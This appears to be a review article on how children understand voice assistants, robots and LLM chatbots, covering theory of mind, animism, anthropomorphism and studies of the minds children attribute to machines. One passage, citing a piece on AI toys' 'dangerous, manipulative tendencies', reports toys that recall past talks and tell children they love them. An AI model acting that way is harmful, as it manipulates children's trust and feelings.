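# How children understand AI systems and other artificial social partners

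## Background: theory of mind and the machines children talk to

People can treat voice assistants, social robots, talking toys and chatbots as social partners. Researchers in developmental psychology and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) group these machines as artificial social entities and study how children understand them. For example, when a four-year-old asks a smart speaker what its favourite colour is and the speaker replies, researchers might ask what the child thinks is answering.

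Lovato, Piper and Wartella (2019) recorded five- and six-year-olds using Google Assistant. The children asked many factual questions, but also questions like "How old are you?" A child might ask this because she believes that something in the device has an age, or she might know that it is a machine and just want to find out what it will say. Her words alone do not distinguish these cases, so researchers need to know what kind of mind, if any, she attributes to the device. To study this, they have drawn on what psychologists already know about how children come to understand people.

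### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. A girl uses it when she sees her brother open the fridge and says that he wants milk and thinks there is some left. A child's understanding of beliefs is hard to test because, if the milk is in the fridge, she can predict where her brother will look from knowing where it is, without considering what he believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978 that using a mistaken belief avoids this problem, and the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built an experiment on the idea in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith adapted it in 1985 into the best-known version, the Sally–Anne task.

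The experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. A child who answers "in the basket" rather than "in the box" has predicted from what Sally believes, not from what the child knows. In the 1985 experiment, 23 of 27 typically developing children, with an average age of about four and a half, chose the basket, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children.

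Most three-year-olds fail this kind of task and most five-year-olds pass it. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies and found the same change across many variants of the task. The youngest children pick the box far more often than chance, so they are not simply guessing. Understanding false belief is only one of several steps in developing a theory of mind. *Weaving a Theory of Artificial Minds* (Bharadwaj and Dubé, 2024) points out that children in China, Iran and Turkey acquire some of these steps in a different order from Western children.

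Researchers have long disputed whether children understand false beliefs before they can pass the spoken test. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a woman who had not seen a toy move from one box to another. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy now was, as if they had expected her to act on her outdated belief. On this reading, children understand false beliefs early, and three-year-olds fail the Sally–Anne task because it also demands language and the self-control to hold back the true answer. Perner and Ruffman (2005) replied that infants could be using a simpler rule that doesn't involve belief, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". The evidence has also weakened since. Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four influential experiments that tracked where people look in anticipation. Only one replicated, and it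 failed too once they removed confounds.

Research on machines relies mostly on spoken tests, so two cautions apply. First, if a three-year-old gets a false-belief question about a robot wrong, that shows nothing about how she understands robots, since she would probably get it wrong about Sally too. Second, Sally is a doll, and children will reason about her beliefs when an adult sets up the story. Leslie and Frith got similar results with human actors in 1988, so using dolls had not distorted the task, but a correct answer about a robot is still weak evidence that the child thinks the robot really believes anything.

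### Anthropomorphism, animism and the media equation

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, especially mental states, to something that is not human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) proposed three causes. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they reason from that knowledge first and correct later if they know something better. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand a thing and deal with it competently. For example, a smart speaker that suddenly starts to play music is easier to handle for someone who decides that it "misheard". The third is sociality motivation, the need for company, which makes lonely people more likely to attribute human qualities to a machine.

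The first cause should strongly affect young children, who have had years of practice with people and almost none with software, and so have little knowledge with which to correct their assumptions. But the causes are hard to tell apart in practice. Strathmann, Szczuka and Krämer (2020) observed that children anthropomorphised a voice assistant less as they used it more. The children may have learned what sort of thing it was, or it may have become predictable enough that they no longer needed to explain its behaviour.

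Animism means attributing life to something that is not alive. Jean Piaget, who made it a central topic of child psychology in the 1920s, thought that young children see intention everywhere because it is the only kind of cause they understand. Susan Carey (1985) argued that children make these mistakes because they lack biological knowledge. Until they learn how eating, growing and dying are related, they have no good way to tell which things are alive, and the mistakes fade by about age ten as they learn this. Unlike Piaget's account, Carey's implies that lessons about animals and plants should help a child classify a talking robot, even if nobody explains how the robot works.

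Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people respond socially to computers and other media even when they know that these are not people. They called this claim about behaviour the media equation. In the experiments behind it, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) had adults work with a computer tutor and then rate it. The adults praised the tutor more warmly when the same computer asked for the rating, much as they might spare the feelings of a teacher who asked in person.

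Suppose a five-year-old switches off a talking robot at bedtime. If she says it will be sad in the dark, that is anthropomorphism. If she says it is alive because it moves by itself, that is animism. She can believe this without believing the robot has feelings, just as most people think a tree is alive but feels nothing. If she whispers "good night" to the robot and then explains that it runs on batteries, she is doing what the media equation predicts, and a researcher would be wrong to treat the "good night" as proof that she thinks the robot has feelings.

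"Anthropomorphism" and "animism" are easy to confuse, and Bharadwaj and Dubé found researchers using them interchangeably, often without a particular model behind either term. They also pass on a warning from Ying Xu, who studies children and conversational technology, against applying the media equation to children without regard to their cognitive development. The warning seems right, because the media equation is interesting only if people respond socially to machines they know aren't people, and we can't assume a three-year-old knows that.

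### The machines and the studies

In studies of children, "AI" can refer to very different systems. Until recently, a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri worked largely from a script. The software turned speech into text, matched the text to one of the requests its designers had foreseen, and returned a looked-up fact or a stored line. It answered a question about its favourite colour with a line that a person had written in advance, and a question outside its repertoire with an apology. Researchers like these products because children have them at home, but researchers cannot easily alter them, so it is hard to tell which feature a child is responding to.

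Robots also have bodies, which contribute a good deal to how children understand them. The robots in the studies range from Sony's robot dog AIBO to humanoids such as NAO, and many of the older ones could say little. When Beran and colleagues (2011) asked 5- to 16-year-olds who thought a robot was alive to explain why, most said that it looked human and seemed to move on its own, neither of which is true of a smart speaker.

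In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls the machine while the child believes it acts by itself. The experimenter controls every word, including deliberate errors, but the machine's behaviour then depends on human judgement. Pantoja and colleagues (2019) gave three- and four-year-olds talking animal characters and typed the animals' lines from out of sight. The well-timed suggestions kept the children playing together. Because those suggestions relied on a person's skilled social timing, the study does not show whether any product could achieve the same result by itself.

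Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, compose their replies instead of choosing them from a list, and can talk with a child about almost any subject. Manufacturers now put the same technology into toys. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that studies children's use of media, describes these toys as stuffed animals, robots, dolls and other voice-activated devices that go online to simulate conversation. According to *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026), they may bring up past conversations, ask about the child's day and say they love the child.

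These differences limit how far findings about one machine apply to another. A scripted assistant broke down often, and each breakdown gave the child a hint that no person was listening. An LLM breaks down less, and when it goes wrong it tends to produce a fluent falsehood that a small child cannot detect. A child who told researchers in 2019 that her speaker had no feelings was judging a device that rarely claimed any, so her answer may not apply to a plush toy that says it loves her. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* reports that Amazon has since added the more capable Alexa+ to its home devices, including ones styled for the youngest users, so the "Alexa" in a 2019 paper may be quite different from the "Alexa" in a kitchen today.

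A study's design matters about as much as the machine. In some experiments children meet a robot for twenty minutes in a laboratory, and in others they only watch a film of one. Children's responses in a first encounter also partly reflect novelty. Kanda and colleagues (2007) left a robot with elementary-school children for two months and found that the children asked it fewer personal questions over time. This result, at least, seems to hold for newer technology. Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) found that eight- to ten-year-olds with an LLM chatbot also began with questions such as "Do you go to school?" and gradually moved towards requests for help and information.

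Bharadwaj and Dubé's scoping review, which maps the field without pooling results, shows that most of the evidence available when LLMs arrived came from studies of robots. They searched five databases for work published after 2010 on how people under 18 understand computers and AI systems as social agents, screened 2,540 articles and kept 70. Of these, 43 (61%) dealt with robots, 16 (23%) with voice assistants, two with smart toys and one with a chatbot. The samples were small. Of the 62 articles that had a sample to report, 28 had 40 participants or fewer and only seven had more than 100. Only six studies took place entirely in children's homes.

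The theories came mostly from the study of people. Among 157 citations of a theory or framework, anthropomorphism accounted for 25, animism for 15 and theory of mind for 11. Only five went to a theory of artificial minds, meaning an account of what people think an AI system knows and why it acts. Another 72 went to various ideas that Bharadwaj and Dubé filed as "other theories" or "social interaction frameworks". They conclude that the field needs a theory made for machines. Their counts show that it lacks an established one, but borrowed theories might turn out to be adequate. A single reviewer selected and coded the articles, and the review did not assess their statistical strength, so it indicates which ideas researchers use but not which are correct.

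### How many children use them

As far as their parents know, young children are more likely to encounter a voice assistant than a chatbot at home. Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,054 parents of a child aged 12 or younger. Pew's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* gives the breakdown by age for May 2025.

| Age of child | Ever uses a voice assistant | Ever uses an AI chatbot |
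|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 12% | no figure |
| 2 to 4 | 27% | no figure |
| 5 to 7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 53% | 15% |

Children themselves report much higher chatbot use than parents do. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Part of the gap must be growth in use, since the surveys were more than a year apart, and the questions also differed. But parents can only report what they have noticed, which probably explains some of the gap too.

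Estimates of children's AI use vary a good deal with the wording of the question. In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS found for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) that 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds used some form of AI, including the automatic summaries above search results. The share for chatbots was 58%, still above the "nearly half" in the October report for the same ages. Estimates vary more for younger children. In THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% of US parents said that their child of eight or under had used AI for school-related learning, which presumably includes apps that hold no conversation.

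Outside the United States, surveys mostly ask about AI in general. About seven in ten European children use some form of generative AI, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 children in 17 countries. Many of them encountered it in a search engine or messaging app without choosing to use it. In Britain, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they use AI, and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or as a friend, according to DIGIT's report on research by the regulator Ofcom. In China, more than 60% of 8,563 school pupils surveyed in 2025 had used AI, according to Huxiu's *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026). Primary-school pupils were the most likely to chat with it or confide in it.

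Figures for AI toys are the newest and the least settled. In December 2025, SSRS polled 1,004 US parents of children aged up to eight for *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children*. Klein reports that 15% had already bought such a toy and another 10% "definitely" planned to. A British poll of 1,000 parents for BSI, the national standards body, put ownership among children up to 16 at 50%. But it counted all "AI-enabled toys and devices", including tablets, so the share with a toy that can talk with them is probably much smaller.

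## Whether children see AI as alive, as a machine or as something in between

A child with a talking machine at home has to work out how it compares with the people, animals and objects she already knows. For about a century, psychologists have studied how children distinguish living from non-living things. Piaget's and Carey's accounts have shaped this research most, and they lead to different expectations about how children will see a talking machine.

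### What Piaget and Carey would expect

Piaget asked children whether things such as clouds, bicycles and the sun were alive, and sorted their answers into four stages. At first, children count anything active or useful as alive. Later they require movement, then movement that starts by itself, and they don't restrict life to animals and plants until around 11 or 12. On this account, a five-year-old should call a smart speaker alive because it does things, and a nine-year-old should say it isn't because it doesn't move. Both should say that a robot that walks by itself is alive.

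According to Carey, young children understand people's wants and feelings well before they understand biology, so they use what they know about minds to explain bodies and living things. On this view, a four-year-old thinks that people eat because they want to, and judges whether other things are alive by how much they seem like people. A talking machine should mislead the child because it resembles a person in the ways she relies on to make that judgment. Once she has learned enough biology, she should stop calling it alive, whether or not it moves.

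Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano argued that preschool children already have a simple but workable understanding of biology. If so, even a five-year-old who knows that a robot doesn't eat or grow should conclude that it isn't alive, however well it talks.

### What children call a smart speaker

Xu and Warschauer asked 28 children aged three to six what they thought they were talking to when they used a Google Home Mini. Each child spent about 40 minutes with the speaker, which asked about the child's age and favourite colour, read a story with questions along the way, and then answered the child's own questions (Xu, 2020, *Learning with Conversational Agents*). Sixteen children (57%) called it a device, a phone, a robot or some other artefact. Five (18%) called it human, and one of these said it was a girl. The other seven gave answers that fitted neither group, such as "a sound we can't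 see" and "something very special that can talk like us but not a person".

The children also drew the speaker. Half drew machinery, often wires and microphones inside a circle. One drew a girl without arms or legs, and another drew a person inside the speaker with the food that person needs. For 24 of the 28 children, the drawing matched what they had said, which makes the answers of children this young easier to trust.

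The seven children in the middle group are harder to interpret. One of them answered "Google is Alexa, Alexa is Google", which doesn't place the speaker between a person and a machine. The researchers had also programmed the speaker to say that it shared the child's favourite colour, so children had some reason to suspect a person. All the six-year-olds described it as technology while younger children were divided, but the sample is small, so this only hints at a difference by age. The result also doesn't refute Piaget, since a child can say "robot" and still believe that robots are alive.

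Festerling and Siraj found a similar view among six- to ten-year-olds in *Alexa, what are you?* (2020). Many explained Alexa in terms of "computer chips" and "hard disks". Some reasoned that a machine can never be more intelligent than its maker, because people have to put their own intelligence into it. The children expected voice assistants to be faster and more accurate with facts because the assistants are programmed and connected to the internet, but they expected people to be better at conversation, common sense and creativity. They knew that Alexa was a machine and were working out how it differs from a person.

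### Movement, responsiveness and the word "alive"

Both of these studies used commercial voice assistants, so neither can show which features make a child think a machine is alive. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, varied the features themselves. They showed 120 Korean children, 40 each aged three, four and five, short films of a woman talking to a humanoid robot about half a metre tall. The robot behaved differently in each of four films:

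- It stood still with a blank face and uttered nonsense syllables.
- It stood still but conversed sensibly, with facial expressions to match.
- It moved its head and limbs at random while uttering nonsense.
- It moved, conversed and changed its expression in response to the woman.

After each film, the researchers asked whether the robot was alive. They then asked whether it needed food or water, whether it grew, whether it breathed, whether it was born or made by people, whether it could feel happy or unhappy, and whether it could think.

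| Age | Judging it alive | Giving it biological properties | Giving it feelings and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No reliable difference between the robots | More than older children did | Tended to do so for all four robots |
| 4 | No reliable difference between the robots | Seldom, for any robot | Most for the robot that moved and responded |
| 5 | More often if it responded; movement made no reliable difference | Seldom, for any robot | Mainly for the robots that responded |

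More than 70% of five-year-olds said the robot that both moved and responded was alive. According to the paper's abstract, movement mattered to four-year-olds, and they called the randomly moving robot alive more often than the still, responsive one. But the differences between the four robots at this age were small enough that chance alone would produce them about one time in ten.

Kim and colleagues also examined which other answers predicted whether a child would call the robot alive. Among three-year-olds, attributing biological properties to the robot did. Among five-year-olds, biological properties had no reliable effect, perhaps because so few children this age mentioned any, but each psychological property a child attributed to the robot nearly quadrupled the odds that she called it alive. The five-year-olds seem to have used "alive" to mean something close to "has a mind".

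The older children mostly denied that the robots ate, grew or breathed but often called them alive anyway, which is a problem for Inagaki and Hatano's account. Kim and colleagues conclude that Piaget and Carey were right to think that children build up the concept of life gradually. Carey's account seems to fit the findings better. A child who still understands life through wants and feelings should be more inclined to call a robot alive if it answers properly, whereas Piaget's stages give conversation no special role.

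The order of the films weakens the result, though. The blank robot always came first and the one that moved and responded always came last, because the researchers worried that a lifelike robot would influence answers about a plainer one. But children who hear the same questions about increasingly lifelike robots may guess that their answers are supposed to change. The order of the other two films varied, so they offer a fairer comparison. Five-year-olds favoured the still robot that conversed over the one that moved at random, but Kim and colleagues do not report this difference as statistically significant.

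### The proposed new category

An ontological category is one of the broadest kinds into which people sort what exists, such as living things or artefacts. In 2004 Peter Kahn and colleagues suggested that children growing up with lifelike machines may form a new one, and they returned to the idea in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011). They think a child may come to see a robot as a single kind of thing, just as she sees a dog as a dog and not as a list of features. This is a stronger claim than that children give mixed answers, because a child who thinks a robot is clever but not alive might only have combined two familiar ideas.

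Melson and colleagues (2009) let 7- to 15-year-olds play with the robot dog AIBO. Only 21% said it was alive, although most thought it could have feelings and be their friend. The Psychologist reports that nearly half of the children petted it gently despite its metallic surface, and that the researchers saw possible signs of a category "neither artifact nor living being".

Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, set out what it would take to establish an in-between category. Children would have to make sincere judgements that cut across the usual division between living and non-living things. Any likeness they saw to people or animals would have to concern what the machine does, not what it is made of. The judgements would have to last as children grew up, and later generations, raised with better machines, should make them more often.

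The AIBO results meet the first condition. Scaife and van Duuren (1995) provide some support for the conditions about likeness and development. They found that 5-year-olds denied that a robot had a brain, while 7- and 11-year-olds said it had one, though not quite like a person's. When Severson and Carlson wrote, it was still an open question whether children are sincere and whether generations differ.

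### Other explanations for mixed answers

Children's mixed answers may come partly from how the questions are worded. Kim and colleagues offered only "alive" and "not alive", so a child with a third view had no way to express it. An open question would let the child describe that view, but, as Xu notes, English has no ordinary word for something between a person and a machine. What children mean by "alive" also seems to change between the ages of three and five. Poor wording could hide a new category as easily as it could make one seem to exist, so this objection isn't evidence for or against such a category.

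Children may also be unsure. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities*, about three in ten of 166 children aged six to 11 believed that a smart speaker could think for itself, and another four in ten didn't know. A child who doesn't know may say yes to one question and no to the next. Averages can also mislead, because if half of a group thinks a robot is alive and half thinks it is a machine, the average falls in between, even though no child holds that view. But uncertainty can't explain everything, since Kim's older children seldom gave any of the robots biological properties, and children who were guessing would have done so more often.

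Children who treat AI as alive may well be pretending, since about two-thirds of children aged three to seven have imaginary companions, impersonate characters or give personalities to toys. Severson and Carlson doubt that children do this with robots. In pretend play the child decides who the teddy bear is, whereas a robot has a built-in personality. Children also know from about age four that fictional characters aren't real. Santa Claus is an exception, largely because adults encourage children to believe in him. Parents who call a smart speaker "she" may be encouraging a similar belief, in which case the child is mistaken rather than pretending.

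Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*, provide a useful comparison with dolls, which children certainly do animate in play. They asked 143 American children aged seven to 11 to tick which of nine kinds of thing had each of 15 properties. Five properties concerned biology, five concerned intelligence (such as calculating and remembering), and five concerned psychology (such as feeling sad and sensing how someone feels). These are the average scores out of five for eight of the nine:

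| Kind of thing | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Plants | 2.55 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 |
| Computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| Dolls | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Humans scored under three for intelligence, so the children must have left many applicable boxes unticked. The families also answered online, and the researchers discarded 137 of 280 responses as unreliable. Comparing rows is therefore more informative than looking at any single number. Voice assistants scored far above dolls for intelligence, so the children were probably not just pretending that the assistants were intelligent. The gap for psychology was much smaller, so they could more easily have been pretending that the assistants had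 feelings.

The same table supports a simpler explanation, that children combine properties they already know. Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, points out that plants, germs and spirits are also hard to class as either living beings or objects, and people lived with all of these long before robots. She separates what kind of thing a robot is from what makes it behave as it does. People explain a robot's behaviour by its goals and memory, as they would a person's, but they don't expect it to fall ill or grow. On this view, a child can apply her ideas about minds to a robot without applying her ideas about bodies, and she doesn't need a new category to do so.

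Weisman's explanation seems more likely for now. If children put talking machines in a category of their own, we would expect them to judge voice assistants very differently from smartphones. In the table, the two look much alike, though voice assistants have a slightly higher psychology score. However, judgments about one property at a time can't show whether a child sees talking machines as a single kind of thing. A better test would be to teach a child a new fact about one talking machine and see whether she extends it to other talking machines but not to phones or people.

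### What LLM chatbots might change

None of these studies asked children to classify a chatbot built on an LLM. Kim's results give some reason to expect younger children to find one more lifelike than a scripted speaker. Sensible replies were the cue that best distinguished the robots for five-year-olds, and an LLM replies sensibly to far more of what a child says. But the robot in the films also had a face and a body, and the effect of its replies may depend on these.

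Older children may lose some of the evidence they have used to tell machines from people. Children in Festerling and Siraj's study pointed to the assistants' weak conversation and lack of common sense, but these weaknesses are much less obvious in an LLM. Children could still reason from how the machine is made, as those who talked about computer chips did. Researchers could find out what evidence children use by repeating Xu and Warschauer's open question with a chatbot, then asking the same children again a year later.

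## Which thoughts and feelings children attribute to AI

A child who has decided that a smart speaker is a machine can still think it knows things, hears her or likes her. Psychologists often sort such judgements using a distinction that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner drew in 2007. They asked adults to compare the mental capacities of characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God, and found that the answers varied along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and act. Experience is the capacity to sense and feel, for example to feel hunger, fear or pain. The adults rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, God the opposite, and the robot as having some agency but almost no experience.

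Mistakes about agency and experience have different consequences. Children who overestimate a toy's agency may believe whatever it tells them. If they overestimate its experience, they may worry that it is lonely when they go to school.

Two dimensions may be too few, though. In a similar study in 2017, Kara Weisman and colleagues found three clusters of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. The body cluster included hunger and pain, the heart cluster included happiness and knowing right from wrong, and the mind cluster included seeing and remembering. Seeing sounds like experience, but a robot with a camera does see in some sense, and a child who says so doesn't necessarily think that the robot feels anything.

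### From yes-or-no answers to a profile

The Attribution of Mental States questionnaire gets round this problem by scoring five domains separately. In the version that Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, a child looks at a picture of a person or a machine and answers yes or no to 25 questions, five in each domain. Each yes earns one point, so a domain score runs from 0 to 5 and the total from 0 to 25. Suppose that a six-year-old answers first about a robot and then about a woman:

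| Domain | Examples of what the questions cover | Robot | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | Seeing, hearing | 4 | 5 |
| Emotive | Being happy, being sad | 2 | 5 |
| Intentions and desires | Wanting, preferring | 4 | 5 |
| Imaginative | Pretending, joking | 1 | 4 |
| Epistemic (to do with knowledge) | Understanding, learning | 3 | 5 |

The robot's total is 14, an average of 2.8 per domain, and the woman's is 24, an average of 4.8. The robot scored 2 for emotions because the girl said yes to happiness and one other feeling but no to anger, sadness and fear. Another child could give the robot the same total with full marks for emotions and none for knowledge, and would have a very different idea of what it can do. The answers about the woman also help show whether a child understood the questions, because a child who says a woman can't see probably didn't.

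The questionnaire's format cannot record doubt. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023) reports that four in ten of the Scottish children in the study said they didn't know whether a smart speaker could think for itself. The questionnaire would have scored each of those children either 0 or 1.

### Robots in pictures and machines on film

Manzi and colleagues asked Italian children aged five, seven and nine the questions, and analysed the answers of 144. Each child saw a picture of a person and a picture of one robot. Half saw NAO, which has legs, hands and a simple face, and the others saw Robovie, which has wheels, arms without hands, and a microphone where its mouth would be.

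The children gave the person an average score of 4.6 per domain and the robots 2.7, so they said yes to roughly half the questions about a robot they had seen only on paper. The robots scored highest for intentions and desires, about a point higher than for perception and emotion, and lowest for imagination. Children also attributed more thoughts and feelings to NAO than to Robovie. The published averages are 3.98 for NAO and 3.40 for Robovie, but they seem to combine each child's answers about the robot and the person, since both are well above 2.7. If the two groups rated the person alike, the gap between the robots was about twice the difference between those averages.

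Unlike a picture, a film can show what a machine does. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed short films to 127 American children aged four to 11. The films showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner finding its way around furniture, an Alexa speaker answering a man's questions, and a NAO robot reciting lines from a movie with gestures. If a child said that a machine had a certain capacity, the interviewer asked whether it had "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot" of it. Each item was therefore scored from 0 (none) to 3 ("a lot").

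The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. Questions about hunger, pain, fear and being tickled formed one cluster, which they labelled "experience". Questions about thinking and knowing good from bad belonged to another, labelled "mind". A third concerned how people should treat the machine.

On the mind questions, NAO averaged 1.19, Alexa 1.06 and Roomba 0.66. On the experience questions, NAO averaged 0.83 and Roomba 0.35, and Alexa did not differ reliably from Roomba. Children thus rated Alexa, a speaker without a face or limbs, about as high as the humanoid robot NAO on mind, but lower on experience. Perhaps children take talking as a sign of thought and a body as a sign of feeling, but the three products differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this. The averages are also low, since a score of 1 means only "a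 little bit".

"Having feelings" clustered with different attributes for Roomba and Alexa. Children who said that Roomba had feelings also tended to say that it could be hungry or in pain. For Alexa, having feelings and getting upset clustered with thinking instead. Children who say that a device has feelings may therefore mean something bodily when they talk about a vacuum cleaner and something more like an attitude when they talk about a speaker, so it is risky to treat every question about feelings as a question about experience.

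Some children justified their answers with what they had seen the machines do. A six-year-old said of upsetting Alexa, "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that'". A seven-year-old said that people send a Roomba to clean, so "basically it has to move no matter what". The six-year-old was judging from a scripted assistant's failure to understand her. An LLM would probably have apologized or offered sympathy, and she might then have drawn the opposite conclusion.

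### Voice assistants and the gap between thinking and feeling

Studies have also found that children attribute only some aspects of a mind to voice assistants. In Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021), six- to ten-year-olds attributed some mental and social capacities to a familiar assistant, and younger children did so more than older ones. In Xu and Warschauer's study of the Google Home Mini, most children aged three to six thought that the speaker could think and remember, but fewer thought that it had emotions. The children often explained their answers by saying that it could talk with them and respond to what they said.

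The tendency to attribute more agency than experience also appears in research on generative AI. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged six to ten a "SmartBot" that wrote a story about space and made a picture of a dog on request. The children then answered eight yes-or-no questions about it and about a human teacher. They attributed similar agency to both but less experience to the SmartBot, and 95% said it wasn't alive. One of the four agency questions was whether the SmartBot or the teacher always gives correct information. A child can answer no about a teacher without doubting that she has a mind, so this question may have made the two look more alike in agency than the children thought they were.

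Averages can hide disagreement between children. Brink (2018) showed films of a humanoid robot to children and teenagers aged 3 to 17 and grouped the participants by their answers. More than half credited the robot with little agency and little experience, while about a quarter credited it with a lot of agency but little experience.

The way children give their answers also affects the scores. In the tick-box survey by Festerling and colleagues, voice assistants scored under one out of five for psychology, far below the 2.7 that robots scored in Italy. But a child can skip a box without thinking about it, whereas a child answering aloud has to respond to every question, so it is safer to compare scores within a study than between studies.

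### Telling stories with an LLM character

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, used the questionnaire to ask children about an LLM character they had talked to. (Pilyoung Kim's group is not the team that made the Korean robot films.) The 23 American children were five or six years old, and only two had used an AI chatbot before. They met Fluffo, an animated red panda with an expressive face. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated Fluffo's lines, and a researcher checked each one before the software spoke it.

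Each child drew a picture with a parent and then told stories about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes. In one session she talked with Fluffo, in another with her parent, and in the last with both. The researchers varied the order of the first two sessions but always put the joint one at the end. Afterwards, the children answered the questionnaire about Fluffo and about the parent. These are the average scores out of five, from the 20 or 21 children who answered each part:

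| Domain | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotive | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imaginative | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Epistemic | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Parents scored reliably higher than Fluffo in every domain, so the children did not treat the AI as equal to a person. Kim and colleagues single out perception and knowledge as domains where the AI scored especially high. The gap between Fluffo and the parent looks smallest for knowledge and largest for emotion, but the test of whether the gap varied between domains fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

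Some of the "yes" answers are also defensible. Fluffo took in what a child said and used it in the story, which is close to what many adults would call hearing and understanding. The belief that it could see would be harder to defend, because the system received only the child's words.

The table has no row for intentions and desires because the researchers dropped that subscale after finding that 12 of the 23 children had missing data for it. The omission matters because the Italian children rated robots highest in that domain. Fluffo's scores are well above the average of 2.7 for robots in the Italian study, but without a scripted Fluffo for comparison, we can't tell how much the LLM contributed. The difference could also reflect that the American children were younger than most of the Italian ones and had talked with a friendly cartoon animal instead of looking at a picture of a robot.

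The study found no link between how much of a mind children attributed to Fluffo and how much they talked to it or whether they preferred it as a partner. Eight of 19 children liked the session with Fluffo best, seven the joint session and four the session with their parent. When the researchers asked whom they would choose next time, 10 of 20 children wanted both partners. With so few children, the study could have missed a weak or moderate link between attributing a mind to Fluffo and talking to it or preferring it.

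During the stories, the children wore a cap for functional near-infrared spectroscopy. The cap shines near-infrared light through the skull, and detectors measure how much returns. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs this light differently from oxygen-poor blood, so researchers can estimate where blood flow has increased, which usually means the brain tissue there is more active. Movement disrupts this method less than it disrupts a scanner, but the researchers still had to exclude five children, leaving 18 usable recordings.

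The researchers were most interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is often active when people think about what someone else knows or wants. On its right side, children who gave Fluffo higher perceptive scores showed more activity when they were alone with it (r = 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (r = −0.66). Scores and activity were unrelated when children were with only the parent. The difference between the sessions remained after the researchers corrected for testing several brain regions and after they adjusted for age and sex.

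Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks the chatbot perceives her works harder to guess what it has in mind, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies. They also give reasons for caution. The joint session always came last, so Fluffo may simply have become familiar by then. The two correlations are also not fully independent, because the researchers measured activity in each session against the child's average across all three. A child who was above her average with Fluffo alone therefore had to be below it in at least one other session. Finally, activity in this region doesn't prove that a child was thinking about a mind, since the region is also involved in other kinds of thinking.

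An exploratory analysis found that children with more activity during the session with Fluffo alone reported feeling more scared (r = 0.59). The researchers did not correct this result for the number of relationships they examined, and they asked about mood only once, after all the sessions. The average "scared" rating was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, so most children must have reported no fear, and one or two frightened children could have produced the correlation. The result is a reason to ask about fear in a larger study, but it doesn't show that chatbots frighten children who see minds in them.

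### What a yes answer shows

A yes counts the same whatever the child's reason for saying it. A girl who says that Fluffo can be happy may believe it, but she may also be describing a character in a game, being nice about someone she has just met, or saying yes because an adult asked. Each reason would leave different evidence, but most studies so far were not designed to find it.

A bias towards answering yes is the easiest explanation to examine. Fritzley and Lee (2003) asked young children questions about familiar and unfamiliar objects and found that two-year-olds said yes far too often. Four- and five-year-olds showed no such bias when they understood the question, and tended to say no when they didn't. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that a yes bias might still partly explain why the younger children in their study attributed more to machines.

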